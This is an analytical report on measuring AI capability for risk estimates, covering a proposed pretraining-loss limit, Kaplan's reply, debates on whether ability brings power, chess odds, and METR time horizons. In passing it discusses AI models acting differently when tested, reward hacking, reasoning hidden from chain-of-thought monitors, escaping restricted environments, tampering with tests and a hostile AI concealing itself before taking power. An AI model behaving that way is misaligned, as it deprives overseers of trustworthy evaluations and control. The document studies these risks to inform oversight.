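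Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on perplexity (a function of a model's loss) and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as finding a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Benchmarks test for abilities people already have in mind, but the worrying abilities may be ones nobody has thought to test. New abilities have tended to appear as loss fell, so a limit on loss might guard against untested abilities too.

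The proposal became more urgent because pretraining loss had started falling faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the older rate and between five and six months at the newer one.

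Pachocki listed four weaknesses of the measure:

1. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their results hard to compare.
2. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
3. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.
4. Nobody knows how low it can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

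The first weakness looks fixable. Part of it comes from tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose a model's errors over 1,000 bytes of text add up to 300. The loss is 1.0 per token if its tokenizer divides the text into 300 tokens, but 1.2 if it divides the text into 250 longer ones, though the model predicted the text equally well. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.3 in both cases. Microsoft has already made a direct comparison by using OpenAI's test data and tokenizer. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Developers would still have to agree on which text to use, and a test made of OpenAI's code will favour models trained on a lot of similar code.

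The unknown floor is a bigger problem because it affects how much a given drop in loss matters. If the lowest achievable loss is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same drop removes only 15%. Pachocki expects smaller drops to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. A limit at 0.69 could therefore allow either a small gain in ability or an enormous one.

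People have also drawn the link between loss and particular abilities in hindsight. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the same newsletter, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Mowshowitz also questioned how much of the link is causal, since nearly everything about AI models improves over time, and the same doubt applies to the general factor.

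### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

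The main evidence is a set of models with nearly the same loss but very different capabilities. The losses and Anthropic's index scores below are from Kaplan's post, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column shows scores from Epoch AI's public index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
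| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, while Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored clearly lower on both indexes. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

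The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't change the base model's loss. Pachocki had already conceded this and wanted limits based on other measurements too, so the table shows only that a limit based on loss alone would be inadequate. Pachocki could also reply that GPT-4.5's lower loss represented potential. If OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning as o3, it would probably have become the stronger model. Anyone trying to prevent surprises would want both an index, which measures what a model can do after the training it has had, and the base model's loss, which gives some idea of what it could do with further training.

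Kaplan's second point, as IT之家 reports it, is that developers could game the measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Researchers now use the test in good faith because they want accurate information about their own models, but a limit on loss would give developers a reason to want a worse score. A developer might, for example, train on less text resembling the test data, so that the loss on the test stayed high while the model became more capable in other respects.

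Kaplan's third point is that such a limit would probably make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because they couldn't improve pretraining. When the rewards are flawed, a model can learn to maximize the reward instead of doing the task, or acquire goals its developers didn't intend. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. The two middle-sized models scored in between.

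That would be a strong argument against limiting pretraining if we could take the scores at face value. Kaplan warns that larger models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them, so their good behavior may partly be a response to being tested. Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it in a chain of thought that a monitor could read. This supports Pachocki's worry that falling loss will make models harder to supervise. Kaplan answers that developers can also use more capable models as monitors, and can still catch specific misbehavior such as breaking out of a restricted environment or tampering with a test.

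In place of a single threshold, Kaplan proposes several measures:

- benchmarks of finished models, such as the capability index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research;
- outside auditors who work inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a company uses its newest model internally to develop the next one.

Only the first of these is a general measure of ability. Testing for evasion is closer to the danger that concerns both scientists, AI improving itself without human oversight, and the last two don't require measuring capability. But an agreement with five parts gives companies more to argue about than an agreement on one number, and they may find it harder to check whether their competitors are complying.

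### Forecasting with an index or a loss curve

Past scores on a single index have been a fairly good guide to later ones. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, which is about 13 points a year on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5 scored 150, and ten more months at that rate gives about 161 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, with an uncertainty range of roughly 159 to 165. Few forecasts of individual benchmark scores, which can jump from 5% to 90% in a year, have held up as well.

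An index is also good at ordering models when the gap is large. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, for example, is large enough that a buyer or regulator could safely conclude that o3 was more capable at most of what the benchmarks cover. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.7, but its range overlaps almost completely with that of the model it is being compared with, so the index gives little reason to call either one better.

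Forecasting a particular ability requires more than a single score. A score of 161 can be used to estimate how a model will do on any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known. Nobody knows those values for disabling a power grid or talking an official into handing over a password, and no benchmark exists for abilities that no one has thought of. Loss has the same limitation. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but admits to not knowing what they will be.

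Both numbers are even less useful for measuring power, because they describe a model on its own, without the access its owner grants it, the number of copies running, or the people and other AI systems that might oppose it. A steadily rising index is good evidence for the step in Carlsmith's estimate that says advanced systems will become possible, but it hardly bears on the later step, that misbehaving systems would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Two people could agree on every index score from now until 2070 and still give that later step probabilities of 4% and 80%.

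## Whether greater ability brings greater power

An AI could beat everyone at every test and still have no money, no legal rights and no access to any machine its owner hasn't connected it to. Katja Grace, lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, collected most of the objections to the idea that greater ability brings greater power in AI Impacts' 2022 list of counterarguments. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

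### A genius in the stone age

Grace thinks human power comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation rather than individual intelligence. She disputes an argument that introductions to AI risk often make, that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would dominate people. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what millions of people discovered, wrote down and built, and from banks and messaging networks that let strangers cooperate. Geniuses also live much like everybody else in their own society.

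On this view, a machine as intelligent as one person and cut off from society should achieve about as much as Alice. A machine somewhat more intelligent than a person should not be expected to invent weapons that normally take a whole society to develop. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which leaves them at least as well placed as the simple story about intelligence suggests. Grace also makes an exception for problems that depend on the best single mind. If no mathematician can solve a problem, humanity as a whole can't solve it either, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician surpasses all of humanity on such problems.

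In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also argued that large groups of people are much weaker than their numbers suggest. In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people have to pass on their conclusions in words and can't copy a skill from one brain to another, as AI systems could. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and accepted that this weakens the evidence substantially.

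Copying skills would remove a good deal of waste, because human researchers spend decades learning what others already know. It would help less with physical work, such as building and running the enormous plants that took up much of the labour in the Manhattan Project.

### From apes to people

François Chollet also places most human intelligence outside the brain. He describes our brains as modules in a much larger system that includes our tools and our civilisation, in a summary that Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view.

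The answer works only if better brains explain much of the gap in power between people and chimpanzees. Some of that gap may instead come from people being far more numerous and able to talk. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and no second gain of that size is available to AI.

Yudkowsky raised this objection to himself, and it can be expressed as arithmetic. Suppose a population's power equals its size multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on. Then a thousand creatures that pass on 1% beat any number that pass on nothing. But a thousand AIs that pass on everything would score 1,000, while a hundred million people who pass on 1% would score 1,000,000, so perfect communication would not be enough for the AIs to win.

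He replied that chimpanzees that could transfer skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra, so language and better brains had to work together. He also argued that the printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write, which is odd if only the first threshold brought a big gain. Finally, he found it hard to believe that such a young species had already crossed every important threshold. He admitted that historical growth records can hardly settle the matter.

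The result of the arithmetic also depends on how many AIs there are. A million of them would match the hundred million people. Grace treats the total amount of AI thinking as an open empirical question. In Grace's view, AIs that together slightly exceed von Neumann probably can't take over the world, and AIs equal to a million human civilisations probably can. The share of that thinking that serves the AIs' own goals also matters. If AIs do as much thinking as ten billion people and use a millionth of it to pursue power unnoticed, that is equivalent to 10,000 people working on it full time.

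Yudkowsky's best evidence that greater ability is useful comes from the size of the human brain, which uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra thinking must have helped them survive and reproduce.

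This is a good argument against steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that greater intelligence brings greater power. Having more children is different from having more control over events. Von Neumann, for example, had only one child. Yudkowsky himself describes our brains as adapted mostly to modelling and outwitting other people, and an ability can help individuals compete with each other without giving the whole group more control over its surroundings. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours.

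### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky borrowed a number from reactor physics to describe what might happen above the human level. In a nuclear reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, it would be the amount of further improvement in thinking that each unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI improves steadily, much as the world economy has grown. If it is far above 1, AI improves explosively.

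The speed of growth also depends on delays. The first reactor, in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rewriting software takes much less time than building chip factories, so two people could agree on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible and still disagree on how long governments would have to respond.

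Yudkowsky expects a high *k* and short delays, but says that nobody can yet calculate either. Even a known *k* would describe only how thinking produces more thinking, not how it produces power. For that, he supposed that an AI would learn to predict the structures of proteins, order custom proteins from laboratories by email, and use them to build molecular machines. He thought that molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon after structure prediction. AI largely solved structure prediction in 2020, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. AlphaFold, the program responsible, was a specialised tool with no plans of its own, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but it suggests that the steps after structure prediction are harder than Yudkowsky expected.

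### What differences between people can show

Grace points out that great intelligence doesn't seem to bring people great power. By the figures she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

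The income figures come to between about $200 and $620 per IQ point. At that rate, Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 would earn about $1.3 million to $3.9 million a year more than an average person, which is less than some people already earn. This estimate isn't credible, since an IQ that high has no real meaning, but it illustrates how little the data can establish about minds outside the human range. The data do show that scoring higher than 97.7% of the population brings a modest income advantage when everyone has similar tools and legal rights. But the people in the data also think at similar speeds, have one body each, and compete with many others who are just as clever.

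Grace uses chess to answer the possible objection that people are too much alike for us to learn anything from such comparisons. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between random moves and amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion in 1997.

Estimates of the gap below the human range vary too widely to be much help. At one extreme, the human range is five times as wide as that gap, and at the other it is narrower. The four decades that computers took to cross the human range in chess are better evidence, because they show that AI doesn't have to go from average to superhuman overnight. But they don't show how far above people a machine can go, and chess ratings can't test whether greater ability brings greater power, because being good at chess brings hardly any power.

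Grace also goes outside the human range by comparing other species, noting that elephants are more intelligent than gnats yet do not rule them. But humans, the most intelligent species, are an exception, since they have a great deal of control over what happens to elephants. Perhaps extra intelligence brings little power until a species can make tools and plan together, and much more after that.

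### Capability without power

The distinction between capability and power is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which defines power as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better technology and knowledge.

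Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. For people to lose control, capable systems must first gain a great deal of power, which must then lead to the loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that power, and they recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires.

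Grace's points about money, allies and legal standing support this approach. If an AI's owner receives all the income from its work, the AI can do billions of dollars' worth of work and accumulate nothing. But some capabilities can be used to take power that nobody granted. A cut-off may not work against a system that is better at hacking than the people who installed the cut-off, and restrictions on owning property may do little to limit a system that can persuade people to act on its behalf.

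Narayanan and Kapoor also say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Grace similarly argues that an AI artist working alone would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use an image generator. Having a skill built in mainly helps with quick tasks. Someone who can multiply in their head may save money on groceries, but has little advantage in buying a house, when anyone has time to use a calculator.

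A reader of Grace's list replied that if AI is better than a person, two AIs working together will beat a person working with an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for chess, where the human partner can hardly do better than accept the engine's move, but they think few important tasks are like that. However, they also warn that when a person has to approve every action, the person tends to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins.

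Comparing a misbehaving AI with a person who has AI tools also assumes that the tools will help the person. People can't rely on an assistant to help them against a misbehaving AI if it is a copy of the same system. Different systems, trained independently, would be more useful, provided they don't share the fault.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adopt technology slowly and that benchmark scores can exaggerate usefulness, but thinks they understate AI's impact. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to gain power slowly when people have to grant it, but a weaker reason if an AI takes power without permission.

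Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers Grace's points, or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. One could, for example, accept everything Grace says about AI that is slightly better than people and reply that developers will keep making it more capable. A capable enough AI could presumably overcome today's defences despite having no money or rights. But defences also improve, and people may have other AI systems to help them, so the capability an AI would need could keep rising.

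### Room above human level

An AI can be far better than people at a task only if far better performance is possible. Grace gives the examples of forks, which are already nearly as good as they can be, and weather forecasts, which chaos limits however clever the forecaster is. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room above human level overall, although the amount varies by task. In contests, a small lead may be enough to win, but improvements on both sides can cancel out, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

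Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think such outcomes depend heavily on chance and that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible. They also doubt that existing persuasion tests are relevant. In some tests in one study, participants had nothing to lose by being persuaded. In others, they would give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

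Yudkowsky sees far more room for intelligence above the human level. People write software with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows, and most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He knows of no reason why improvement should suddenly become much harder just above that level.

Both sides could be right about their own examples. Calculators are far better than people at multiplication and have gained no power from it, so a risk estimate should be based on how far AI could surpass people at tasks that do confer power. Even if AI could barely surpass people at one of those tasks, that limit might not be much protection. An AI that was no better than a good pollster at predicting an election might still be able to change the result by hacking the count.

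### Chess at odds

In chess, one can measure how much skill is worth in resources, because the stronger player can give "odds" by starting with pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, whose rating was about 1,100, played at such odds against Stockfish 14, a chess engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. On equal terms, that rating gap would give titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

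With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, titotal and Stockfish won two games each. With one rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed about 30 more to get a win.

The winning method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, titotal started the queen games with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the count would be 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur with no hope of beating a grandmaster. titotal pointed out that an amateur can win with an extra queen.

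But Stockfish isn't designed to play at odds. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so it doesn't set traps that a weaker player would fall into. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions for odds games. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on one of their methods, explains that earlier versions got worse at odds play if they examined too many positions, because they began to play like ordinary engines. The paper reports that the new method fixed this and added about 150 Elo points against people online.

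The specialised versions can give away a surprising amount. The results below come from a forum thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), and two reports by Leela Chess Zero's developers, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| What Leela gives up | Opponents | Human's thinking time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 88% of 16 games |
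| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% of 59 games |
| A rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% of 31 games |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% of 34 points |

Xiong won a $300 prize for being the first player to come out ahead in the last of these challenges. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

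Losing a rook weakens Leela much more when its human opponents have longer to think. The Leela Chess Zero project calculates that, with a rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones. Its developers estimate that a player rated about 2,400 would have an even chance against it in a slow game. On the rough assumption that Leela at full strength is about as good as titotal's Stockfish, losing a rook lowers its rating by about 640 points in fast games and nearly twice as much, about 1,150 points, in slow ones.

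As engines improve, they can give up the same material and still match stronger opponents. An early version that gave up a queen for a knight had a rating of about 2,250 on the chess site Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By March 2026 the developers thought that about 2,800 was fair. The first figure is for somewhat longer games, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement was clearly large. An estimate of a safe material advantage based on titotal's results would have been far too low for the newer engines.

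### Why the exchange rate may not carry over

Unlike a chess player, who can't recruit more pieces, an AI might earn money, copy itself or win allies before anyone realised there was a conflict. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. titotal agrees that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But people's initial advantage could be much greater than an extra queen. They might have every army in the world, while the AI still depended on them for electricity.

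The human players also had to play without engines, and the organisers of the Leela challenge would have refused the prize to anyone they suspected of using one. A beginner with an extra rook would almost certainly beat Leela by playing the moves Stockfish suggested. In a real conflict, people could try to use other AI systems in this way, if they had any they could trust.

An advantage in resources is also worth less to people who don't know how to use it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Chess players have had centuries to learn how to use an extra piece, while governments have no such experience of fighting an AI.

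Success also means something different in a conflict with an AI than in chess. People would keep control if the conflict ended in a draw, and they won or drew 13 of the 31 slow rook games, or 42%. But a chess player who loses can play again, and people who lost to an AI might not be able to. If people had to play five such games without losing any, with a 42% chance each time, their chance of succeeding would be about 1.3%.

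## Measuring an advantage task by task

In chess, a skill advantage can be measured by how many pieces the stronger player can give up and still have an even game. No comparable measure exists for the conflicts that matter in AI risk, but we can at least measure how well an AI does against named people at the tasks that bring power. Bostrom's six tasks are a reasonable list of these, and he called great skill at any one of them a cognitive superpower. An AI could have one superpower without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

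| Superpower | What testers can measure | What the tests tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Success and speed on AI research tasks | Choosing which research is worth doing |
| Strategising | Accuracy of forecasts | Planning against opponents who adapt |
| Social manipulation | Changes in people's stated attitudes | Getting people to act at a cost to themselves |
| Hacking | Success against simulated networks | Defenders who respond |
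| Technology research | Success on problems with checkable answers | Physical experiments and manufacturing |
| Economic productivity | Quality of finished professional work | Clients, colleagues and changing instructions |

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a common form for such comparisons in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). An AI is a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who get time t for the task. A (t,n)-AGI beats n experts who work together for time t. A one-minute AGI would beat experts at tasks like answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI would beat them at running a large project. On this scheme, superintelligence is something like a (one year, eight billion)-AGI.

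Ngo's version has two units, the number of experts and the time they are given, whereas "far more intelligent" has none. The two can't be combined into a single unit. Thirty experts working for a day and one expert working for thirty days both supply thirty days of work, but the thirty would do better at reading a warehouse full of documents, and the one would probably do better at proving a theorem. An AI could therefore beat either and lose to the other. "Most cognitive tasks" also doesn't specify how much each task counts, and an AI could fail at most tasks but be better at hacking than any human. The scheme is more useful for estimating risk when applied to a single kind of task, which is roughly how the best-known measure of AI progress works.

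### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
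2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR checks for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has a simple form in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the 50% horizon, t is the task length, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

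Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. The odds of success are therefore 1 to 1 on a 16-hour task and 4 to 1 on a task a quarter as long, so β is about 1 and halving the length of a task doubles the odds. On a one-hour task the odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%.

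Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that these systems' real problem is reliability. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, Mythos Preview would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The relevant success rate depends on the harm. A criminal who can try to break into a thousand networks does well with a 5% success rate. An AI that would be shut down after one failed attempt to escape its developers' control needs a rate closer to 99%, so its 50% horizon would overstate the danger.

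The horizon is not the time an AI spends working, and an AI may not solve every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### Running out of hard tasks

The first five rows below come from the larger set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The last row comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

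| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

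The top of the interval is about four times the bottom for GPT-4 and thirteen times for Opus 4.6. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable, so the score for Mythos Preview is at the edge of what the tasks can measure.

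A similar problem had appeared earlier with shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. According to the critique, people were drawing large inferences from just 14 tasks.

The obvious remedy is to use longer tasks. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. Thirty such tasks with three people each would come to $720,000, which an AI company could easily afford. Finding experienced programmers who can spare a month is harder. Even in the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26.

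Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November. They added open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized MIT Technology Review's coverage.

METR has measured the growth rate of time horizons better than their level. Its original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old task set (4.6-fold growth per year) and 131 days on the new one (6.9-fold), though the models measured on each differed slightly.

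Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily double its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length were for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference to difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee's remark that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 could is accurate if "harder" means that the tasks take humans longer, but it doesn't establish more than that.

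### Whose hours?

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have never seen the code before and have nobody to ask. METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that someone who knew the project would be quicker. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and consists largely of METR's own peers.

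The human times can also be too short. METR averages only successful attempts, so if three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the average leaves out the two slower people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, counted the failed attempts and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that error alone could put the 12-hour horizon anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

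The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected, because if METR had timed people who were all twice as slow, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are longer than their measured times suggest, and growth has been faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

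For a risk estimate, then, the trend is safer to use than any single value. Most objections to the baseline undermine the claim that a model can do 12 hours of work, but not the claim that horizons have been doubling every four to seven months.

### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and are scored by a program. Witkin quotes several ways METR said they differ from real work: they involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom punish a single mistake. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

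This matters more for Bostrom's tasks than for ordinary programming. Politics, business strategy and hacking a defended network all involve other agents, scarce resources and mistakes that can't be undone. A test without those features leaves out much of what makes the tasks hard, and probably overstates the AI's ability.

Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Anthropic said the attack would take an expert over 10 hours. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Neither completed the attack on a harder network. The institute noted that its networks have no active defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

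Data from inside the AI companies give a rough idea of the gap's size. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a 16-hour horizon and β at 1, the predicted success rate on a three-hour task would be about 84%. OpenAI's figures suggest a 50% horizon of a little over two hours.

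After adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, Naam puts the 80% success horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap must come from the human baseline, since Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If that explained a full factor of ten at OpenAI, messiness and everything else would have to explain only a factor of about three.

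A constant 33-fold gap would also matter less than its size suggests, because it amounts to five doublings, or under two years at one doubling every 131 days. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, dates forecast by extending METR's line will be further off each year. Five months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is growing, so it is important to keep comparing real-work horizons with the benchmark trend.

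Models are further behind on work that needs judgment, as Kelly Hong's test of real work at Epoch AI suggested. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. But METR rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

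### Win rates and paid projects

Another approach compares finished work rather than how long tasks take people. For its GDPval test, released in September 2025, OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then saw the AI's work and a human expert's work without labels, and said which was better or called it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 led at first, winning or tying in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

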